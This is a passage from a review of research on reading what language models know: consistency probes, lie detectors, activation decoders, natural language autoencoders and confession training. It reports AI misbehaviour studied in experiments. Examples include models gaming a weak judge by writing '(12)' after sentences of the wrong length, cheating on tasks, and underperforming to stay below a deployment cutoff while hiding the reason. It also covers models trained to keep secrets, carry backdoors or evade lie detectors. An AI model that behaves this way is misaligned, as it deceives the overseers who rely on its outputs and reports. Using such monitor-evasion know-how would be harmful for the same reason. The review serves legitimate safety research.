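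Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, it got 71.2% right. Asking the models directly, and adjusting their answers so that each option came up equally often, gave 67.2%, while a supervised probe reached 83.7%. They also put a list of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This made little difference to most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was an early sign that a probe might keep tracking the right answer when the model's output does not.

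### Why consistency does not single out truth

The two statements in a pair differ in truth, but they also differ in many other properties. Suppose the prompt mentions that Alice thinks a film review is positive. She would agree with "the review is positive" and disagree with "the review is negative". A probe that outputs 1 for the statement Alice accepts and 0 for the one she rejects has a loss of [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0, so even a perfect truth probe can't have a lower loss.

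Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can achieve zero loss by sorting questions into any two groups, however arbitrary. If *h* is 1 for questions in one group and 0 for those in the other, the probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* has zero loss. They also prove, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that for any probe and any choice of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers. These proofs do not establish whether a linear probe can compute an arbitrary sorting from real activations, or whether training would find it. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so they ran experiments on three language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

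In the first experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In the second experiment, they added Alice's opinion, chosen at random, and the unsupervised methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

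In a subtler experiment, the model had to infer Alice's opinion. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic, correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies. Two other unsupervised methods still classified most of the company texts correctly. A supervised probe did well in every experiment, so the activations contained information about the correct answer, and the unsupervised methods had picked out something else when they failed.

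Farquhar and colleagues say that the probe in the Alice experiments may be reading the model's representation of Alice's opinion, but it may only be detecting whether the word "positive" at the end of the prompt matches the word used in Alice's opinion. They also found that CCS gave much the same answers as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction in which the data vary most and ignores consistency. Most of CCS's original success seems to have come from the paired statements, where truth happened to be the most prominent difference left after normalisation.

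Levinstein and Herrmann got worse results with CCS than Burns and colleagues did. On simple facts and their negations, their probes reached a low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probes were mostly detecting the negation, which normalisation was supposed to hide. A later paper, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, to remove other prominent features too. This may remove a distraction like "Banana", but the loss still rewards any remaining feature that changes within each pair.

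Could a stricter consistency test do better? Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no set of coherence rules would be enough. For any statement *x* and any property *P*, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(*x* and *P*(*x*)) + Pr(not *x* or not *P*(*x*)) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" obeys this rule of probability just as "true" does. Burns has suggested that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, in which case researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many. To predict text from the internet, it helps to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent. This disagreement matters a lot for the whole approach, and it is an empirical one.

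### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

To test whether a probe reveals what a model knows when its output is wrong, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight base models separately on each of 12 datasets. Each model learns to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition dataset, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another dataset, he says a city is in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero.

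The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and then tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is the same as what the model is about to say, so a probe could learn to detect either one, just as both reporters fit ARC's training set. In Bob's prompts, the two differ. In the most demanding test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition, for example, difficulty was measured by the size of the smaller number.

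They scored the probes by the share of a performance gap that each one recovered:

Share recovered = (*A* − *A*_floor) / (*A*_ceiling − *A*_floor)

*A* is the probe's AUROC for the correct answers. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of a probe trained with Bob's labels on his own prompts. In the demanding test, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best method, logistic regression (an ordinary supervised linear probe) on paired statements, scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

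Probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe on the kind of prompt used for training. This rule needs no labels for Bob's prompts, so someone with an untrusted model could also use it.

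CCS recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions. Fitting it to all the questions, including those that people cannot label, should in principle have helped, but it reduced the figure to 15%. However, CCS probes rarely switched to tracking the model's output, so a supervised method that shared this tendency might do better than CCS or a supervised method without it.

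In the reverse experiment, probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts also did not follow the model's output when moved to Alice's prompts. It seems that these models represent both answers regardless of who is in the prompt, and that a probe finds the one its labels describe. This is encouraging if the labels are right, but if they contain people's systematic mistakes, the same procedure could find the mistaken answers.

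These are among the best results for truth probes, but the setting is friendly. Bob's errors follow simple rules, one word determines which answer the model gives, and no part of the training rewarded the model for hiding anything from a probe. The models have at most 12 billion parameters, and most of them went through a light form of fine-tuning that changes little in the network. With full fine-tuning, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69% on the models compared. It also varied by subject: 92% for the sentiment of reviews, but 40% for science questions. (Mallen and colleagues used the same models to test anomaly detectors, which flag suspicious answers instead of recovering correct ones.)

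### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went back to consistency but moved the search from activations to labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that a pretrained model (one that has only learned to predict text) finds easy to predict from one another. It scores a labelled dataset *D* by

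*U*(*D*) = *α* × Σ log Pr(label *i* | example *i* and all the other labelled examples) − *I*(*D*)

where the sum runs over all the examples, *I*(*D*) counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and *α* sets the balance. The first part is high if the labels all seem to follow one concept. The second rules out cheap solutions, such as calling every answer true, because two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be right.

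There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds to them. At each step, it picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from a bad start. Afterwards, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

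This method matched fine-tuning on the correct labels in tests on maths solutions and common misconceptions. It was 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, compared with an estimated 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet using only labels produced this way. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests that the method works because coherent labels are those with the shortest description given what the pretrained model has already learned. Seeking them therefore guards against fitting noise, much as a penalty on complexity would.

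But the simplest concept may not be the one people want. Wen and colleagues showed this with a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the task description revealed this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. That failure would be easy to notice, but a model that coherently labelled statements by what people believe would be harder to catch, because its labels would look right to the people checking them.

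Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods on less convenient data. They used CCS, PCA, probes trained on easy labelled questions, and a relative of ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly puts the model's own labels back into its prompt. Earlier work had found its labels to be about as accurate as ICM's. When the researchers added a note to maths problems saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods. When they asked whether politicians' claims were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the claims' political leaning more closely than their factual correctness.

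Canavan and colleagues also tested training data in which 99% or 100% of the examples were harmless, as one would have when looking for rare sabotage. The methods that learn from unlabelled data never exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at separating harmless computer commands from malicious ones. A probe trained on an easy labelled task, comparing numbers, reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on a smaller one. When the data mixed maths with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, the methods' predictions were about as confident for the politics as for the maths. Combining several predictors helped only in some cases. The researchers worry most that such failures would go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

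### Information a model has and information it uses

A probe that does well on questions with known answers shows only that the activations contain enough information to work out those answers. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster does very well by predicting the opposite of what the uncle says, but the forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs. A probe likewise learns whatever weights make its answers accurate, and the language model may never combine its activations in that way.

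Harding's work gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property such as truth. The pattern has to carry information about the property, the model has to use the pattern in its task, and the pattern has to be capable of being wrong. A good probe score supports only the first condition. The third is a particular problem for supervised probes, because they are scored against correct labels. If a model mistakenly treats a false statement as true, a probe that classifies the statement as true is marked wrong, even though it matches what the model believes.

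Researchers can test the second condition by changing activations and observing the output. Mallen and colleagues found that moving activations along the difference-in-means direction affected their models' answers much more than moving them along the direction found by logistic regression. A direction can therefore be good for reading an answer even if the model mainly relies on a different one.

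Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, build a method around such interventions. The method breaks activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few items from a very large list. It selects features that are more active when the correct answer follows the question than when wrong answers do. Then it checks which features raise the model's probability of giving the correct answer, and pushes the activations in the direction of those features until the model answers. According to the abstract, MechELK identifies latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's output is wrong or evasive.

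This figure is very hard to interpret because it appears only in the abstract, with no baseline, table or definition of the cases it counts. The method's design is a bigger problem, because the equations for choosing and checking features take the correct answer to each question as an input. An ordinary supervised probe needs correct answers during training but can then judge new questions without them. MechELK, as described, is given the answer, finds what makes the model more likely to say it, and counts the result as knowledge if the model says it. It therefore couldn't tell a vault owner whether the diamond was there unless the owner already knew.

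Park and colleagues do not report an obvious control, which would be to give the method a wrong answer and see how often it "elicits" that instead. The comparison with CCS, one of the baselines, is also unfair, because CCS doesn't receive the correct answer to each question. The averages reported in the text don't match the main table of results either. They are 84.7% for MechELK, 78.5% for CCS and 75.6% for direct probing, but the six settings in the table average 83.4%, 74.0% and 68.4%. Until somebody reruns the test without supplying the answers, the 78.3% is not evidence that the method can find out what a model knows.

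### From truth probes to lie detectors

A probe that could tell when a model represents its own statement as false would be a lie detector. To test one, researchers need examples of lies, and so they need a rule for what counts as a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains and tests probes on a collection of transcripts called Liars' Bench. In this collection, an answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but a model that follows an instruction to deceive may be closer to acting than to lying, and a probe could score well by detecting the instruction.

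Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined the acting problem in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three language models play characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists, and people reviewed the 8,916 responses. Many of the eight published probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The failures were worst when true and false answers came from the same character, which prevented probes from succeeding by recognising the role.

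Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared lies told on instruction with lies instilled by training. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, four detectors, two of them activation probes, caught instructed lies better in more capable models. Cooney also built 13 model organisms whose written reasoning shows that they believe the opposite of what they say. Both probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse on these models. Only a judge that reads the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. This was partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

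Asking a model whether its statements are true is a surprisingly strong alternative to probing its activations. Researchers at Anthropic asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, including lies the models had been fine-tuned to tell. The average AUROC was 0.82, and the researchers' best technique raised it only to 0.88. But the fine-tuning had not taught these models to defend their lies consistently. A model that had learned to do so might be much harder to catch by asking, and a probe would be most useful for such a model.

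A perfect lie detector would still miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people with statements that are not false. For example, the vault's software might correctly report that the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal when the diamond is gone. A probe that detects falsehood would not flag that statement, so the owner would also have to ask whether the diamond is there.

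Developers could also train a model, deliberately or by accident, in a way that defeats the detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading knowledge that a model withholds and a model trained to evade that method. It recommends using the method only alongside other checks. Any probe whose outputs are used in training carries the same risk, because the model can score better by changing how it represents a falsehood while still stating it.

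## Translating activations into language with a second model

Researchers train each probe to answer one question, which they have to choose in advance. The vault's owner is therefore unlikely to have a probe for a camera flaw that nobody has thought of. To get around this limit, several groups have trained a second language model, called a decoder, to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. With a working decoder, the owner could ask any question about the predictor's state or read a description of it.

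The decoder usually starts as a copy of the target, the model under study. A language model converts each token of its prompt (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. The target's activations are lists of the same length, so a program can insert one where a token's list would normally go. Patchscopes, an early method, does this with a copy of the target without training it further. But that copy has never received a middle-layer activation in that position, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes fine-tuning the decoder as a way around this mismatch.

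### Training on questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a decoder to answer questions from a target model's activations. A commercial language model wrote instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions about their effects and the correct answers. The dataset had 16,732 questions and answers. The target model processed each instruction and a short conversation while the researchers recorded its activations at a middle layer. They inserted these into the decoder's first layer, added a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and used gradient descent to make the known answer more probable. A decoder could score well by reading the instruction's words off the activations, so the researchers sometimes withheld the activations for the instruction and gave the decoder only those for the conversation that followed, which the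 instruction had also influenced.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) expanded the training to about a million examples. They kept the questions about instructions and added yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this statement true?", from seven existing datasets. They also had the decoder predict the text just before or after the tokens whose activations it received. This last task needs no human labels because the answers come from the text itself.

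Their decoder, the activation oracle, has placeholder tokens in its prompt. If *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and *v* is an activation from the target, the program replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. This rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so activations from any layer arrive at about the same strength.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on model organisms that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Other models follow encoded instructions and conceal them. Here the oracle scored 59% against 52%. It was not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, so these results show some ability to generalise. On one of the three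 kinds of secret, however, it did worse than having the model complete a user's message that begins "The secret is", a method that uses no activations.

The oracles also guess when their confidence is low, often wrongly, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that researchers who tried the released oracles on safety tasks found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check. Newer oracles receive more of the target's state. Those in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) receive activations from several layers and are trained on text the target wrote, and the oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer.

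### Reading the activations or guessing the answer

Activations contain a lot of information about the input text, so a decoder may be able to recover the text, or the gist of it, and answer the question as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion. The answer may be correct, but it would tell people nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the input.

The human simulator problem applies here too. Every question in the training data has a known answer, because somebody wrote the instruction or could check whether the statement was true. On these questions, a decoder that answers like a well-informed reader scores the same as one that reports what the target represents. Unlike a linear probe, a decoder starts out as a complete language model, so it already contains a model of human reasoning. Given the vault predictor's activations, it could recover the actions and the footage,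 find nothing suspicious, and report that the diamond is on its pedestal.

Training a decoder to predict the surrounding text requires no human labels, but it directly rewards text inversion, or reconstructing text from the activations. In one experiment at Anthropic, decoders were trained on two or three million examples of reproducing earlier text, then on questions and answers. When asked a question, they still tried to reproduce the text instead of answering.

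Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether decoders provide information that is not available from the input. They first used questions that earlier papers had used as evidence for decoders, such as what a country's currency is or which sport an athlete plays. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the input text and the question, with no activations. Across six kinds of fact, the LatentQA decoder and the control both averaged 64% with a Llama model. With a Ministral model, the control averaged 68% and the decoder 61%.

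They then trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations and asked the questions about the reconstructed text. This method matched the decoder on most kinds of fact but did worse on athletes' sports and positions. So the activations contained enough of the text to explain most of the decoder's score. These controls show that the old questions were a poor test, but not that the decoder was answering from the text.

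For a better test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people. The input contained a person's name, and the decoder had to give details such as the person's country or favourite food. The table gives the LatentQA decoder's accuracy, averaged over six kinds of detail.

| Which model learned the biographies | What the biographies contained | Decoder's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
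| Target only | Details that tend to go with the person's name | 33% |
| Target only | The same details, shuffled among the people | 3.5% |
| Target only | Invented people with invented details | 0% |
| Target and decoder | Invented people with invented details | 24% |
| Decoder only | Invented people with invented details | 27% |

The decoder did fairly well when a name was a clue to the answer and very badly when it wasn't. When the target had learned the shuffled details, the decoder's answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones. The last row is the most worrying, because the target knew nothing about these people and a faithful decoder should have scored zero. In the last two rows, each kind of detail had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Even so, someone relying on this decoder would have credited the target with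 knowledge it didn't have.

The low scores in the second and third rows are harder to interpret. The activations for the name may not have contained the details, and a decoder has trouble producing an invented word it has never seen. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their oracles and got about 14% on open-weight models, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The improvement could not have come from the name or the oracles' background knowledge, so the oracles must have read something from the activations. The fine-tuned target models themselves answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their own knowledge of the facts was unreliable.

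### Rebuilding the activations from their description

One reply is to stop training on answers that people can check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a description of a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation *ĥ*. Training minimises

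*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

over activations from a large collection of text. For each activation, the program samples several descriptions and rewards the verbaliser for those that let the reconstructor come closest. Nobody has to say what the activation means.

They report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

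The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries that Claude writes after reading a passage and imagining what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The verbaliser therefore starts out close to a human simulator, because it learns to imitate guesses made from the text alone. Training on reconstruction then has to make its descriptions reflect the activations. It evidently does so to some degree, because the score before this training is only 0.3 to 0.4.

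Many ELK prizewinners had suggested something similar, and the counterexample to their proposals was a reporter that hides information in its choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the descriptions' meaning. The researchers expect that enough further training would produce hidden codes.

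A description can also identify an activation without describing it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses Chalnev's independent version of the method, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection in its title.

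The descriptions produced by the Claude autoencoders contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean history, a description might name a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't. Deleting a true claim usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. The amount of false detail stayed about the same throughout training. These findings all concern claims about the input text, which people can check by reading it. They have no equivalent way to check a claim about what the model has worked out.

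Another problem for ELK is that the loss counts errors by their size, so leaving out a fact adds little to the loss if that fact takes up a small part of the activation. Whether anyone has tampered with the camera could be such a fact.

### Changing the activations and planting facts

Researchers can test a description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbaliser's description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and carrots to cheese. They had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's activations. At a sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time.

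A second experiment is more convincing. The system prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Opus's activations made odd answers much more common, even though the edit did not supply an odd number to repeat. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce the original setting through Anthropic's public interface.

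Interventions of this kind need an output that depends on the fact in question. Suppose a thief takes the diamond while the camera shows a perfect recording of it in place. Changing "stolen" to "safe" in the description should leave the forecast footage unchanged, so the footage can't show which description is correct. The owner would need another output that depends on the theft, such as a forecast of what a guard will find on opening the vault.

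*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes a simpler check for a related method. The check keeps the list of possible answers fixed, swaps one activation for another, and measures whether the ranking of the answers changes. A decoder that guessed from the question alone would fail, but one that relied on text inversion could pass because activations from different texts would lead it to different answers.

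Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus suspected it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those ten evaluations, Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. A verbaliser could produce these results just because the text resembled an exam. The rate also rose when the researchers pushed the activations towards a representation of being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it, which is more informative. The rates do not measure how strongly Opus believed it was being tested. In one evaluation, Opus wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged.

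The most direct way to test whether a verbaliser is just guessing from the text is to plant a fact in the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses 12 models trained to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying the word. The verbalisers had been trained only on the original models, yet their descriptions stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. A person might guess "moon" from good hints, so these figures should be compared with guesses made from the text alone. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that autoencoders can be reused on lightly fine-tuned models. Reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models they studied.

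Anthropic's test with a planted objective is weaker evidence that the verbaliser reads activations. The target had learned from fake documents about an Oxford study of errors in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training, and had then learned to exploit those errors. The verbaliser sometimes named the study, and AI agents that used it as an auditing tool could find the cause of the target's behaviour without seeing its training data. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so it could have named the study from information in its own weights, without reading the target's activations. That may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what is in the target's weights, but it matters a lot to one who wants to know what the target was using at a particular moment.

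*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a check on whether the knowledge is latent at all, since no decoder is needed if the target model can answer when asked. One of the paper's tests is to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The researchers also asked the target this question directly, in 32 phrasings, supplying either the essay or the verbaliser's descriptions.

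Planted facts can show that a decoder gets real information from activations, but people can only plant facts they already know. Planted facts also can't show what it means when a decoder fails to mention something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts and distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words.

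### Which contents can be put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated how much of a model's internal state is available for the model to report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, requires no decoder. It measures how a small change to an activation at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

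*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Multiplying an activation by *J*, and then by the weights the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many prompts identifies what the model can generally output, rather than what it happens to output in one context.

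When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" at the middle layers and then "seven". When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. Replacing the soccer component with the rugby one made the model answer "Rugby".

The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that combines a small number of these word directions. It contains only 6% to 7% of the variance in the model's representation of a typical concept. They then swapped one concept for another, changing either the part of the representation inside the J-space or the part outside it, at equal strength. Swapping the inside part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the outside part did so in 5%. When they also prevented the concept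 from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the second rate fell to zero. So a model seems to rely on a small fraction of its representation of a concept to report it.

A model can also use information that doesn't enter the J-space. When Sonnet continued a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" did not appear in the lens until the researchers asked when the events took place. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares information in the J-space to a person's deliberate plans, which they can describe, and information outside it to the automatic adjustment of their posture. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

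This is encouraging for some kinds of latent knowledge. Models do much worse at complex internal reasoning when researchers suppress the J-space, and during safety tests the lens picked up words such as "leverage" and "fake" when the model's output did not make those thoughts explicit. So a plan that takes several steps of deliberate reasoning may leave words that people can read. But a vault predictor could use a feature that tracks tampering without ever representing it as something to say, as Sonnet did with the past tense. The lens is also limited to single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several words, even when the model could express them.

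A decoder can learn to read any part of the activations, so it is not necessarily confined to the J-space. It is still unclear whether it can describe the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can find it in the activations. The researchers are unsure whether their autoencoders would detect safety-relevant information stored in this way.

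## Training a model to report on itself

Developers can use probes and decoders to try to read a model without changing it. They can also train the model itself to disclose what it knows or has done. Because the model did the work, it may have information that no outside method can recover. But training has to reward some reports over others, so developers need a way to judge them.

Without such a reward, training may leave reporting largely to chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times on a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned to admit failed attempts, but the reward now depended only on solving the puzzle. After training, the 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In another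 test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects only rounding, and the share of admitted failures still ranged from 19% to 85%.

On average, the 20 runs admitted almost as many failures as the starting model did (63% against 68%), so the reward did not teach the model to conceal failures, but it did little to make its behaviour stable. The use of a fixed polite phrase was equally unstable if nothing in the prompt determined when to use it. When the researchers tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs ended up following the rule perfectly.

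### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward reporting directly. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a second output, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A reward model then scores the confession only for honesty. The score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating.

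OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model had misbehaved in 10% of cases, it would have failed to confess in 44% of those. The 4.4% figure therefore doesn't establish OpenAI's claim that the model is very likely to confess.

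The reward model has no answer key, so the model being trained might learn to fool it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of getting a cheat past the tests. Cheating is then more likely to earn the reward for the answer. To confess afterwards, the model only has to point to the cheat. Even if a false denial would fool the reward model half the time, confessing is the better strategy as long as the reward model accepts true confessions more often than that. A true confession is also easier to grade, because the reward model can check the one fault that was named instead of searching for every possible fault.

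OpenAI tested this argument with a weak judge. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at noticing violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations.

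This is good evidence that training can favor honesty when a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm. A judge that is bad at counting can still recheck one sentence once the model reports that the sentence is the wrong length. The vault's owner might similarly confirm that a particular step replaces the live picture with a recording. But if the attack relies on physics that the judge doesn't understand, an honest confession may be no more convincing than a confident denial.

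When the model failed to confess, it was usually because it was confused or had not noticed its mistake. Confession training therefore does little about errors that the model does not represent as errors. In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to say that its misbehaviour had broken an instruction. Before training, it had often said it was unsure. Results got worse on one test, in which the model learned that scoring above 50% would stop its deployment. It often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. They consider most of these cases borderline, but an investigator would most want to know the reason that the model left out.

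Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is a kind of self-report, though the model writes it to complete the task. In preliminary tests, Barak and colleagues had a monitoring model read either confessions or chains of thought to detect influences such as a hint in the prompt. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with chains of thought. A chain of thought can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, which a confession with a fixed structure may miss.

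But written reasoning can leave out important causes of an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models used hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. If this continues, confessions could be useful, because they worked in OpenAI's tests even when the model answered without written reasoning.

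### Learning from admitted mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training a model to admit small mistakes would also lead it to admit much more serious things. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about high-school facts. The model answered each question correctly in one conversation and falsely in another. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. They trained the model on both its answer and its honest reply, so it learned to make the mistakes as well as to admit them.

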